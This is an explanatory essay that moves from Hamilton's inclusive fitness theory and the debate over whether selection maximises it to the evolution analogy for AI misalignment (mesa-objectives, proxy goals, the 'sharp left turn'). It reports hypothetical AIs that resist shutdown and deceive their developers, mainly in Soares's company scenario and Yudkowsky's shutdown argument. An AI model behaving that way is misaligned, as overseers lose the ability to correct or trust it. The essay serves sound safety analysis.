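# Inclusive fitness and the argument from human evolution to misaligned AI

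## What inclusive fitness is and whether natural selection maximises it

Inclusive fitness is a measure of how an organism's behaviour affects the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The English biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain why animals help one another even when helping harms the helper. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since used the concept too, often calling it "inclusive genetic fitness". Their argument is roughly that evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness, yet humans want many other things, so training an AI system for some goal may not produce a system that wants that goal.

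Training here mostly means gradient descent. A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this might be how badly it predicts the next word of a text. A computer runs the model on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and moves each one a small step in the direction that helps. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times. Any aims the model ends up with come from these repeated corrections rather than being written in by hand. This is why people look for a precedent in evolution, another process of small repeated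 changes.

How good a precedent human evolution is for misaligned AI depends first on whether natural selection maximises inclusive fitness. Biologists have argued about that for decades.

### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, noted that, with very few exceptions, existing mathematical models of natural selection could not explain the evolution of a trait that on average harms the individual that has it. If those models were complete, animals would have no social behaviour beyond mating and caring for their young. But birds give alarm calls that draw a predator's attention to the caller, and worker insects spend their lives raising another female's brood.

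He solved the problem by asking why parental care evolves. A gene that makes a parent feed its young spreads because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. Offspring matter here only because they are close relatives. A full sibling also has a one-half chance of carrying a copy, so a gene for helping siblings can spread in the same way. Biologists call this kin selection, which is natural selection that acts through a trait's effects on relatives who tend to carry the same genes.

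To turn the idea into a quantity, Hamilton altered the ordinary count of an individual's adult offspring in two steps. Take away everything that is due to its neighbours, whether help or harm, leaving the number it would have produced without them. Then add the effects that the individual itself has on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by its relatedness to the neighbour concerned. Relatedness, written r, is 1 for a clone, one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a half-sibling, one eighth for a first cousin and zero for anyone whose kinship is negligible. If a behaviour costs the actor c offspring and gives neighbours b₁, b₂ and so on, then

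inclusive fitness = 1 − c + r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …

where 1 is the baseline that every individual starts with.

The weights are needed because only part of a relative's extra reproduction can make a gene for helping more common. Suppose an animal helps a half-sibling to raise four extra young. On average, a quarter of that extra reproduction consists of copies of the helper's own genes, inherited from the shared parent. The other three quarters consist of genes in the proportions in which the population already has them, so they make the population larger without changing its composition. Hamilton called this the diluting effect.

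From here the condition for altruism follows in a line. Helping raises inclusive fitness when the ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss is greater than 1/r. Write the gain as b and the loss as c, and b/c > 1/r is the same statement as

rb > c,

which is the form that textbooks now call Hamilton's rule. The gain to a full sibling must be more than twice the loss, to a half-sibling more than four times, to a first cousin more than eight times.

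Take the alarm call, which was Hamilton's own illustration, and put invented numbers on it. Calling costs the caller 0.1 offspring, on average, in added risk, and gives one nearby relative 0.3. If the relative is a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than 0.1, and a gene for calling spreads. If the relative is a first cousin, rb is 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.0375, and the gene dwindles. (A whole flock may hear the call, but as Hamilton noted, the predator would hardly have surprised more than one bird anyway, so the size of the audience matters little.)

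### Some things that inclusive fitness is not

An individual's inclusive fitness can differ from its number of children. A bird that warns its sister can have fewer young, on average, than a bird that keeps quiet in the same spot, but a higher inclusive fitness. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) uses a small model to show that the two measures agree when averaged over all the carriers of a gene. Animals live in groups of n, and each altruist loses c offspring and gives every other member b more. Because relatives live together, altruists have more altruists around them than non-altruists do. The average altruist therefore has (n − 1)rb − c more offspring than the average non-altruist, where r is the relatedness between group members. An inclusive fitness calculation gives the same difference. So a biologist who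 knows which animals carry the gene can follow its progress by counting the offspring of all its carriers, but can't work out one animal's inclusive fitness from the number of its offspring alone.

Inclusive fitness credits an individual with relatives' children, at a discount, only if those children exist because of its help. An uncle gets no credit for nephews who would have existed without him. Hamilton's first step is to remove whatever is due to neighbours from an individual's own count, because otherwise the helper and the helped would both count the same extra child. Wild and West (2026) show the resulting error for full siblings in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. Carriers of a gene for helping lose c by giving a sibling b, but they also receive b/2 on average from siblings who carry the gene. If they are credited with both this b/2 and another b/2 for the help they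 give, altruism seems to spread whenever b > c, but the right condition is b/2 > c. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.3, double counting therefore predicts that the gene spreads when it in fact declines.

Inclusive fitness is also different from the good of the species. If an animal helped others at random, carriers and non-carriers of the helping gene would benefit in proportion to their existing numbers, but only carriers would lose fitness by helping, so the gene would not spread. Hamilton's condition also favours taking from distant relatives even when they lose far more than the taker gains. Biologists can describe social evolution in terms of groups as well. Birch and Okasha (2015) explain in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* that altruists do worse than selfish members inside any group, but groups with many altruists may outdo groups with few, and altruism spreads when the second effect outweighs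 the first. For populations that divide into separate groups, this condition is equivalent to a suitably general version of rb > c. Neither the group description nor Hamilton's condition includes a term for the welfare of the species.

Any two human beings share more than 99 per cent of their DNA, but r between strangers is still zero, and the shared DNA does not lead selection to favour helping everyone. This is because r measures how much more likely than an average member of the population the recipient is to carry the gene, and genes that everybody has are not competing with anything. In Levin and Grafen's model, where each animal has one copy of each gene, a relative of a carrier has the gene with probability r + (1 − r)p, where p is the gene's frequency in the population. If p is 0.99, a stranger carries the gene with probability 0.99, which is the average, so r is zero. A full sibling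 carries it with probability 0.995, which is halfway between the average and certainty, so r is one half, as it would be for a rare gene. In a population where everyone helps everyone, a variant that makes its carriers help only their kin will take over, because their help goes disproportionately to other carriers while they still receive help from everyone else.

### Four meanings of "maximise"

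So far this is a theory of which genes spread. The AI argument usually starts from the stronger claim that evolution optimised human beings for inclusive fitness. Hamilton said something similar, that each organism in his model should evolve so that it "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". He proved something narrower. He assumed organisms that breed once and then die, random mating, slow selection and genes at a single place on the chromosome. Under those assumptions, average inclusive fitness always rises if individuals only help their neighbours. If they may also harm them, he could show only that each generation changes in a direction that initially raises average inclusive fitness, but the change might overshoot and leave it lower than before.

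The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes four versions of the claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Each is about either the population's average fitness or the individual organism's, and about either the point where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
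| The population's mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably drives a population towards higher mean fitness |
| Each organism's fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably drives a population towards that state |

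All four face counterexamples. The standard one against MAX-A and MAX-B is a model that the statistician P. A. P. Moran published in 1964, the same year as Hamilton's paper. In it, fitness depends on genes at two places on the chromosome instead of one. Birch reports that mean fitness in the model falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. This happens because selection favours genes that do well in the combinations found in their current carriers, but sexual reproduction breaks up those combinations, so a gene that helped the parent may harm the child. The problem is worse when a trait's value depends on how common the trait is, as it often does in social life. In some models, the population settles at a point of *minimum* fitness.

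Sickle-cell anaemia counts against MAX-C. One copy of the sickle gene protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease, so in malarial regions the fittest people have exactly one. But on average, only half the children of two such parents also have one copy. A population made up entirely of the fittest type would therefore become mixed again within a generation, and the mixture it settles into always includes people who are less fit. MAX-D faces the same difficulty, and also cases that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where each type displaces the one before it and the population cycles without improving.

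Defenders of maximisation can cite two well-known mathematical results. The first is R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, which equates a rate of increase in mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance cannot be negative, this seems to imply that fitness must rise. On the modern reading, however, the theorem describes only the part of the change that would occur if each gene's average effect stayed fixed, and selection itself alters those effects by changing which genes are common. The second is a set of proofs by the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen that link gene frequencies to optimal behaviour. They show that when every organism behaves optimally, selection has nothing to act on at that moment, but they do not show that a population will reach that point or stay there, as the sickle-cell case illustrates.

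Birch concludes that theory alone does not support any of the four claims as a universal law, which leaves open that they hold in some cases. A reasonable reply is that genetic obstacles of the sickle-cell kind are temporary, because a mutation will eventually get round them. That may be true where the environment stays stable for long enough, but whether it did is an empirical question for each trait. Where an organism does look superbly fitted to its surroundings, Birch advises inferring that the special conditions for maximisation probably held in its past. The AI argument's premise that "evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness" therefore needs further defence.

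### The quarrel over Hamilton's rule

A more public dispute is about Hamilton's rule itself. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who had once been a prominent supporter of kin selection, wrote in *Nature* that the rule "almost never holds". The next year, 137 people signed a rebuttal. Birch and Okasha show that the two sides were largely talking about different versions of the rule. If b and c are fixed payoffs, so that a given act always has the same effect on the number of offspring, the rule is exact only when payoffs add up. Often they don't. For example, two hunters together may catch more than twice what one catches alone. But one can also define b and c statistically, by finding the straight-line relation that best predicts an individual's fitness from its own genes and its partners' genes across the whole population. With that definition the rule is always true,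 however complicated the interactions.

A second paper by Birch, *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), compares the statistical rule to the statement that a candidate wins an American presidential election if and only if the candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes, which is correct but useless for predicting the winner. The statistical b also need not measure help. Nowak's side devised the example of a "hanger-on" trait that makes its bearers seek out thriving individuals and do nothing for them. Fitness is then correlated with having a hanger-on for a partner, so b is positive even though the hanger-on provides no benefit.

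Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, takes this further. The method that yields the always-true rule yields a whole family of them, one for each assumption about how genes affect fitness. The simplest ignores social effects entirely. The next is rb > c. A third adds a term for what partners achieve only when both cooperate, each benefit having its own measure of relatedness:

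r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c.

Every rule in the family gets the direction of selection right in every case, including the one that leaves out social effects, so generality doesn't make rb > c special. The rule to use is the one whose b and c stay constant as the make-up of the population changes, and which rule that is depends on the trait. This seems right, and it resolves much of the dispute. If it is right, biologists should ask which version of Hamilton's rule fits which behaviour, rather than whether the rule holds.

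It leaves open whether inclusive fitness, the property of an individual, is worth keeping. When two cooperators together produce a surplus, Hamilton's definition doesn't specify whose inclusive fitness it belongs to, as Levin and Grafen admit. They argue that the problem is usually small. Suppose most birds call on 50 per cent of occasions and a mutant calls on 51 per cent. The direct effects of the change on the mutant and its neighbours are proportional to 0.01. The non-additive effect, which arises only when a mutant and its mutant relative both make their extra call on the same occasion, is proportional to 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. If complex adaptations build up through many such small changes, as Hamilton believed, then the effects do add for practical purposes. Critics reply that this defends one doubtful assumption with another. Theoretical work since Hamilton suggests that early steps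 towards an adaptation can be fairly large and that steps become small as the organism nears the optimum, so the approximation should be best for traits that selection has already refined.

Levin and Grafen also make a practical argument, which is probably their stronger one. A field biologist can watch who helps whom, count the young of helpers, recipients and bystanders, estimate r from a pedigree, and test a prediction without knowing any of the genes involved. The alternatives require genotypes that fieldworkers rarely have. An animal's own behaviour can also change its inclusive fitness, whereas the help it receives depends on others. Researchers have used inclusive fitness successfully to study microbes, insects and vertebrates, and the critics have no comparable record. But Levin and Grafen acknowledge that biologists test particular hypotheses about behaviour on the assumption that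 organisms maximise inclusive fitness, and can hardly ever test the assumption itself.

More recently, Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, accept that organisms maximise something but dispute what it is. They object to excluding the offspring that an individual owes to help from others. A termite queen cannot reproduce without her workers, so excluding the offspring she owes to them would leave none, and it would seem that selection could never favour being a queen. They propose counting all of an individual's own offspring and adding its weighted effects on relatives, a measure they call "folk inclusive fitness" because many biologists already define inclusive fitness that way.

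Wild and West replied in November 2026 that one removes only the effects peculiar to an individual's own surroundings and keeps whatever help is normal for the whole population. The queen is then no longer a problem. If she produces f offspring with the help of a worker related to her by r, swapping roles would lose her f and gain her rf, leaving her worse off because r is less than 1. The folk measure counts children twice, as in the sibling example above. Fromhage and Jennions knew this and proposed correcting it by asking how the total would change if only this individual behaved differently. In the case Wild and West work through, the corrected measure gives ordinary inclusive fitness.

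Wild and West have the stronger algebraic argument. Their claim that the critics misread Hamilton is less convincing, because Hamilton wrote that one removes "all components" due to the social environment, which a plain reader would take literally. Their narrower reading does describe how modellers have used the concept. Either way, the two sides differ over how to calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, and once each has made its corrections, they largely agree about which genes spread.

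### Spreading, seeming and wanting

People who say that evolution maximises inclusive fitness may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

They may mean that inclusive fitness describes which genes spread. For changes of small effect, this is about as secure as anything in evolutionary theory, and even the critics accept that kin selection happens. But the claim does not imply that selection ever produces the best possible organism. In Birch's version, which is defensible, inclusive fitness is the standard by which a small change counts as an improvement, and how often improvements accumulate is a separate question.

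People who say that natural selection maximises inclusive fitness may mean that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise it. This is a useful working assumption and is approximately true of some traits in some populations, but it needs checking in each case. It is most reliable where the environment has changed little for a long time.

Or they may mean that organisms want to maximise inclusive fitness. Nothing in the biology supports this, and none of the biologists in these disputes asserts it. Hamilton qualified his own statement with "appears". The theory applies even to bacteria, which have no desires, and a bird that feeds its chicks needs only an urge to put food into open beaks, not an idea of relatedness. Selection acts on the effects of that urge. An urge that tracked inclusive fitness well enough in the environment where a species evolved would survive selection as easily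 as a desire for inclusive fitness itself, and would be much simpler to produce. The AI argument needs a case where there really was selection by a criterion but the organisms don't desire to meet it, and humans are the only species we can ask about their desires.

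## Whether humans want something other than inclusive fitness

Humans became the standard example largely through three blog posts from 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky borrowed a distinction from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would work out what would best spread its genes in each situation, and then do it. An adaptation-executer has the traits that spread its ancestors' genes, and keeps using them even where they no longer help. Tooby and Cosmides held that real organisms are adaptation-executers.

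Yudkowsky's example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people could find, and overeating does harm, but people like the taste as much as ever. *Adaptation executors*, an entry in the LessWrong Wiki, points out that if taste tracked fitness, someone whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

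Selection has had no time to correct this. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the usual approximation for how long a helpful mutation takes to reach a whole population:

generations = 2 ln(N)/s,

where N is the size of the population and carriers have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. With a million people and a 1 per cent advantage, the answer is 2,763 generations, or about 70,000 years. Most such mutations never get that far. The chance that one spreads at all is about 2s, which here is 2 per cent, and an adaptation that needs several mutations usually has to wait for each in turn.

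Selection produced a liking for sugar, and not a wish to spread one's genes, because animals had brains long before any of them could reason about reproduction. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky grants that a creature that wished only to spread its genes is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that it needed food to reproduce, and it would give up sweets on learning that they did harm. But early animals couldn't foresee that eating fat in autumn would lead to offspring the next summer, and they didn't need to if they found fat rewarding. By the time human ancestors could make elaborate plans, they already had rewards for food, sex, status and much else, and the easy next step was to plan how to get more of them. Replacing these rewards with a single wish would have meant rebuilding the brain and supplying it with knowledge that biologists acquired only in the last century.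 Without that knowledge, an early human who set out to maximise inclusive fitness would have done it badly.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the vocabulary that AI researchers now use for this. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most organisms, such as plants, are more like the bottle cap. Humans do search, so they are optimizers produced by another optimizer, evolution.

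When one optimizer produces another, the first is the base optimizer, and the criterion it selects by is the base objective. The second is the mesa-optimizer, and it pursues a mesa-objective. If gradient descent produced a model that makes plans, gradient descent would be the base optimizer, low loss the base objective, the model the mesa-optimizer, and the goal of its plans the mesa-objective. In the human case, natural selection is the base optimizer, inclusive fitness is the base objective ("to a first approximation"), the brain is the mesa-optimizer, and whatever people want is the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the mesa-objective and the base objective. It is separate from the older problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers intended.

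Hubinger and colleagues express the relation in two lines:

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, π is a way of behaving, E is an average over situations, O_base is the base objective, and O_mesa is the mesa-objective, which is the model's own objective. Training selects parameters by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the base objective, while the model selects its behaviour by the mesa-objective. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through behaviour, and won't correct one that leads to good behaviour in training. Suppose an agent learns to find the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent with the objective of reaching doors will score the same as one with the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will still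 navigate skilfully, but to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why a stand-in, or proxy, for the base objective is often easier to learn than the objective itself. A proxy can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can just avoid the table leg. A proxy can also be simpler to specify. Early humans could not have inferred from anything they saw or heard that DNA exists, so the genome would have had to specify the idea from scratch, while food and pain connect directly to the senses. Finally, a process that improves a mind in small steps will tend to produce the pursuit of food before the pursuit of fitness, because knowing how food affects fitness is useless to a mind that doesn't know how its actions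 affect food.

In a footnote, they call the evolutionary comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Others have relied on it more, and their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness in the ancestors of humans.
2. Humans became able to understand inclusive fitness and to pursue it deliberately.
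3. They do not pursue it for its own sake.
4. So strong optimization for a goal need not produce a mind that wants that goal.

The first premise is safe to accept for small changes, but doubtful if it means that selection brought humans anywhere near a maximum. The second has been true only since 1964, two or three generations ago, so selection never acted on people who knew what inclusive fitness was. Most of the dispute is about the third, which some people test by what humans want, others by what humans do, and others by how many humans there are. These tests give different results.

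### What people want

People enjoy sex with contraception about as much as sex without it, whereas a fitness-maximizer would take no pleasure in sex that had no chance of helping its genes. The use of contraception is weaker evidence that humans want something other than inclusive fitness, because a fitness-maximizer would sometimes use it too, to space births so that more of its children survived. Donating sperm takes a man a few hours and can give him children whom other people will feed and educate. Men who wanted inclusive fitness above all would compete to donate and offer their life savings for a place, but most men never consider it.

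Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a harsher test in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a thing that will spread your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. To a person who wanted only inclusive fitness, this would be practically the best offer imaginable, but almost everyone finds it abhorrent. In a milder version, you give up only your enjoyment of beautiful sights in exchange for a mechanism that serves the same functions more reliably, such as steering you towards safe places with plenty of food. Most people would still refuse, even if the offer included an adjustment to cancel any loss of attractiveness to mates.

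Wanting children is different from wanting copies of one's genes, so the fact that many people want children very much, some more than anything else, doesn't show that they want inclusive fitness. Soares asks whether parents would think that nearly everything of value had been lost if their children could somehow exchange their biological bodies for silicon ones. Presumably most would go on loving their children. Adoption is a more familiar example, since many parents love adopted children who are not their genetic relatives.

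Answers to imaginary offers are reasonable evidence of what people care about, though poor evidence of how they would act. The answers here all agree, so the third premise is secure on this test. The critics discussed below mostly accept it but dispute what follows from it.

### What people do

People could behave in ways that maximise their inclusive fitness without wanting to, but at first sight the birth rate rules this out. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, and nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, are below 1.4. Africa, at 4.0, is the only region above replacement, according to the Pew Research Center. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026),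 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate that humanity is now probably below replacement, which no war or pandemic had ever brought about. They found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of the 236 countries they examined, with none levelling off.

Low fertility doesn't prove low fitness, however. As Mace points out in *When not to have another baby*, an animal that bred at the maximum possible rate would not succeed. Parents have limited food, time and money, so having fewer children and providing well for each might leave them more grandchildren. This is the quantity–quality explanation of small families. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found some evidence of this trade-off. In a modern version of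 the theory, rich parents have few children in order to pass on their advantages intact, and the benefit to their genes comes several generations later.

The rival explanation is adaptive lag, which means that human psychology is still adapted to conditions that no longer exist. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit family size to gain them, because rich and respected parents used to have more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but nearly every child survives however much they spend. So parents keep having fewer children for the sake of status, although status no longer brings more descendants.

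Deciding between the two requires records that cover several generations. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, their parents, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. People from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, after adjusting for the parents' social position. They were also much more likely to go to university. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of the parents who had small families still had some of this advantage. But they were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40 than the descendants of large families, and they had no more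 children.

Goodman and colleagues also compared how many children each of the 13,672 people had with an estimate of their long-term fitness. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. For example, a person with two children who will each have one more child, and a grandchild who will have two, scores 0.5 + 0.5 + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5. The correlation between number of children and this total was 0.84. The relation was close to a straight line over the whole range, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. If medium-sized families had done best in the long run, the line would have bent downwards somewhere. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

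This counts heavily against the quantity–quality explanation, at least for Sweden. But the evidence comes from one cohort in one rich country with a generous welfare state, and the data are observational, so people with many children may have differed in other ways that helped their descendants. The measure also leaves out help to other relatives, so people with few children could in principle have made up the difference by helping their siblings have more. But a niece or nephew counts half as much as a child, so each child forgone would have to mean two extra nieces or nephews. It is hard to believe that this happened on any scale when siblings were having small families too.

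The third premise therefore also holds for behaviour, though a little less securely than for desires. The Swedish parents evidently wanted well-educated, prosperous children, and they were good at getting them. The AI argument depends on this combination, in which a mind competently pursues a proxy that has stopped serving the original criterion.

Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, replies that most people still want and plan to have children, and that birth rates have been falling for only a short time. That is fair, and selection may eventually reverse the fall. If the wish for a large family is even slightly heritable, the straight line in the Swedish data means that selection now favours it. Yudkowsky allowed that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that care only about fitness. But the argument concerns what selection had produced by the time humans invented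 contraception, and a later correction wouldn't change that.

### How many people there are

The most optimistic critics judge the outcome by population. There were 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations, and few large wild animals come anywhere near that number. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the evolution of the human brain was a success for alignment, because brains became enormously more powerful in a short time and the species flourished. He doesn't think it matters that individuals want things other than inclusive fitness. In his view, evolution works through many imperfect variants, so the only correct way to measure the result is across the whole species.

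Katja Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023) that humanity as a whole is "weirdly aligned with natural selection". In Grace's broad sense, natural selection favours whatever tends to come into existence and stay there, whether or not it is made of genes. Grace argues that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which is a narrow target to hit with urges that evolved for life in 200,000 BC. Grace doesn't claim that individuals are trying to maximise success in this sense.

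Both arguments concern how much harm the mismatch has done, not the third premise, which is about what people want. Population size is a doubtful measure even of that harm because, as Hamilton's theory implies, selection can favour a gene while the whole population shrinks. One reader who answered Grace made this objection. Another observed that survival is useful for almost any purpose, so creatures with all sorts of goals would try to survive and spread. The second reply seems more damaging, because an AI system's skill at surviving would not reassure developers who had trained it to do something else.

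The past also doesn't settle what should count as success. Evolution so far is equally consistent with a process that rewarded copies of genes in DNA, in any material, or even in accurate computer simulations. If people one day replace their DNA with something better, they will have succeeded by some of these criteria and failed completely by others. Cannell answers that this hasn't happened, and that speculation about the future is not evidence. That is true, but forecasts are a problem for Cannell's measure too. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's figures imply a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, as IntelliNews reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

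Cannell's optimism depends on his expectation that power will be spread among many AIs, each at least slightly inclined towards human welfare, whose other aims would conflict and cancel out. A reader asked him whether it would be a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell said no, and compared it to one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He put the chance that such a world would still do well by inclusive fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent, which leaves a large chance of disaster. If his expectation about many AIs is wrong, the fact that there are now eight billion humans offers little reassurance.

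### Whether selection had a target

Sotala's main objection is to the first premise and its connection to the conclusion. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not a target that selection aims at. What selection favours also keeps changing, and sometimes reverses. Among some bacteria, a strain that makes a poison and its antidote will wipe out vulnerable neighbours. Once all the survivors carry the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't make it. When the poison has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was rewarded for winning throughout its training and was able to work towards that goal the whole time. Human ancestors never had one consistent criterion, and for most of their history they lacked the intelligence to pursue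 one. Developers can give an AI both, so Sotala thinks we should expect it to be much more reliably aligned with its goal than humans are with fitness.

A reader replied that the two cases are more alike than they look. In Go, a tactic that beats weak opponents stops working against strong ones, but the criterion is still winning, just as the criterion was still leaving descendants while the bacteria changed. The reader added that the argument doesn't require a single fixed goal anyway, only drives abstract enough to produce very different actions when circumstances change. For almost all of history, people could do nothing to eradicate a disease, but the curiosity, kindness and fear of death they already had eventually led them to eradicate smallpox.

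Sotala answers that our ancestors would have understood this and might have cheered the doctors as heroes. If AIs carried their drives into new situations in that way, he argues, people would generally be happy with the result. He accepts that an AI's behaviour could diverge by an unknown amount from what its training rewarded, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history shows the divergence will be catastrophic by default.

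He seems right about the stronger claim and about humans being a poor test of what a steady criterion would produce, since the criterion in our evolution kept shifting. His argument doesn't change the result of the desires test, because he agrees that people don't want fitness for its own sake and denies only that this was a failure to hit a target. But a steady criterion isn't enough to make an AI want the right thing. In the maze with the red doors, the reward never changed, and the agent that wanted red things still received the full reward.

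## Whether AI training resembles evolution

The maze agent's pursuit of red things caused no trouble until someone rearranged the maze. In 2022 Soares predicted the same kind of failure on a much larger scale and called it the "sharp left turn". He predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training, but that its alignment won't extend with them. In his view, the AI will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without having practised its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon although selection had never favoured good rocket engineers. Soares doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

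Soares argues from human evolution. People didn't start eating for the sake of inclusive fitness when they became able to reason about it. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

Soares imagines a company that trains AIs in many games and simulations. The AIs pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AIs suddenly become much more capable. What they learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works, because it helps with everything, but they begin to resist shutdown and to deceive the staff where that is useful.

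Yudkowsky explains this asymmetry in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the same year. If an AI has a false belief, "reality hits back": its predictions fail, the loss rises, and gradient descent corrects it. Since there is roughly one right answer about how the world works, many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills. But a mind can have any of countless goals without contradicting itself, and, as with the red doors, the loss can't distinguish between values that produce the same behaviour in training. Greater ability also makes some of the values that developers want harder to instil. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI stays switched on, so Yudkowsky compares training a capable planner to accept shutdown with teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that understands arithmetic. The lesson might hold on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

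The asymmetry is real but limited, because developers can correct an AI's values whenever they notice that something is wrong, even though contact with reality doesn't correct them. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem are better placed than natural selection was. The argument is therefore strongest if AI abilities grow too suddenly for anyone to notice and respond, and the main precedent for that is the sudden growth of human abilities.

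### Why human abilities took off

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a different explanation of the evolutionary precedent. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only the genome is passed on, with slight changes from selection. Pope roughly estimates that if a human brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes to the genome.

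Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This assumes that a change to a brain and a change to a genome are equally valuable, which is only a guess, but culture would still be far ahead if the estimate were a thousand times too high. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, with no sudden leap, and progress sped up because people could now pass on some of what they learned.

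AI developers have no obstacle that large left to remove. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, not on millions of small ones whose results they delete. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would help only modestly. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner whose reward doesn't depend on what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimization than was used to build it, and never intervene. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps, since other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars when that company's cars exploded.

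Pope's separate objection about values is that each modern person is the product of a new training run. Their brain has learned in modern surroundings since birth, so they aren't a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and now behaves oddly in the modern one. Evolution also shapes values only indirectly, through a genome that builds a brain that then learns, while gradient descent adjusts the trained system itself.

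In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes this history. Animals already had ways to pass information on outside the genome. They teach and imitate, transmit microbes and hormones, and leave behind useful structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which looks useful for copying a parent. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that monkeys didn't do more of it. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a new kind of search across many brains that happened upon fire, language and trade. In that case, the leap may have depended on finding particular ideas rather than on how much each generation could pass on, and AIs might happen upon something comparable.

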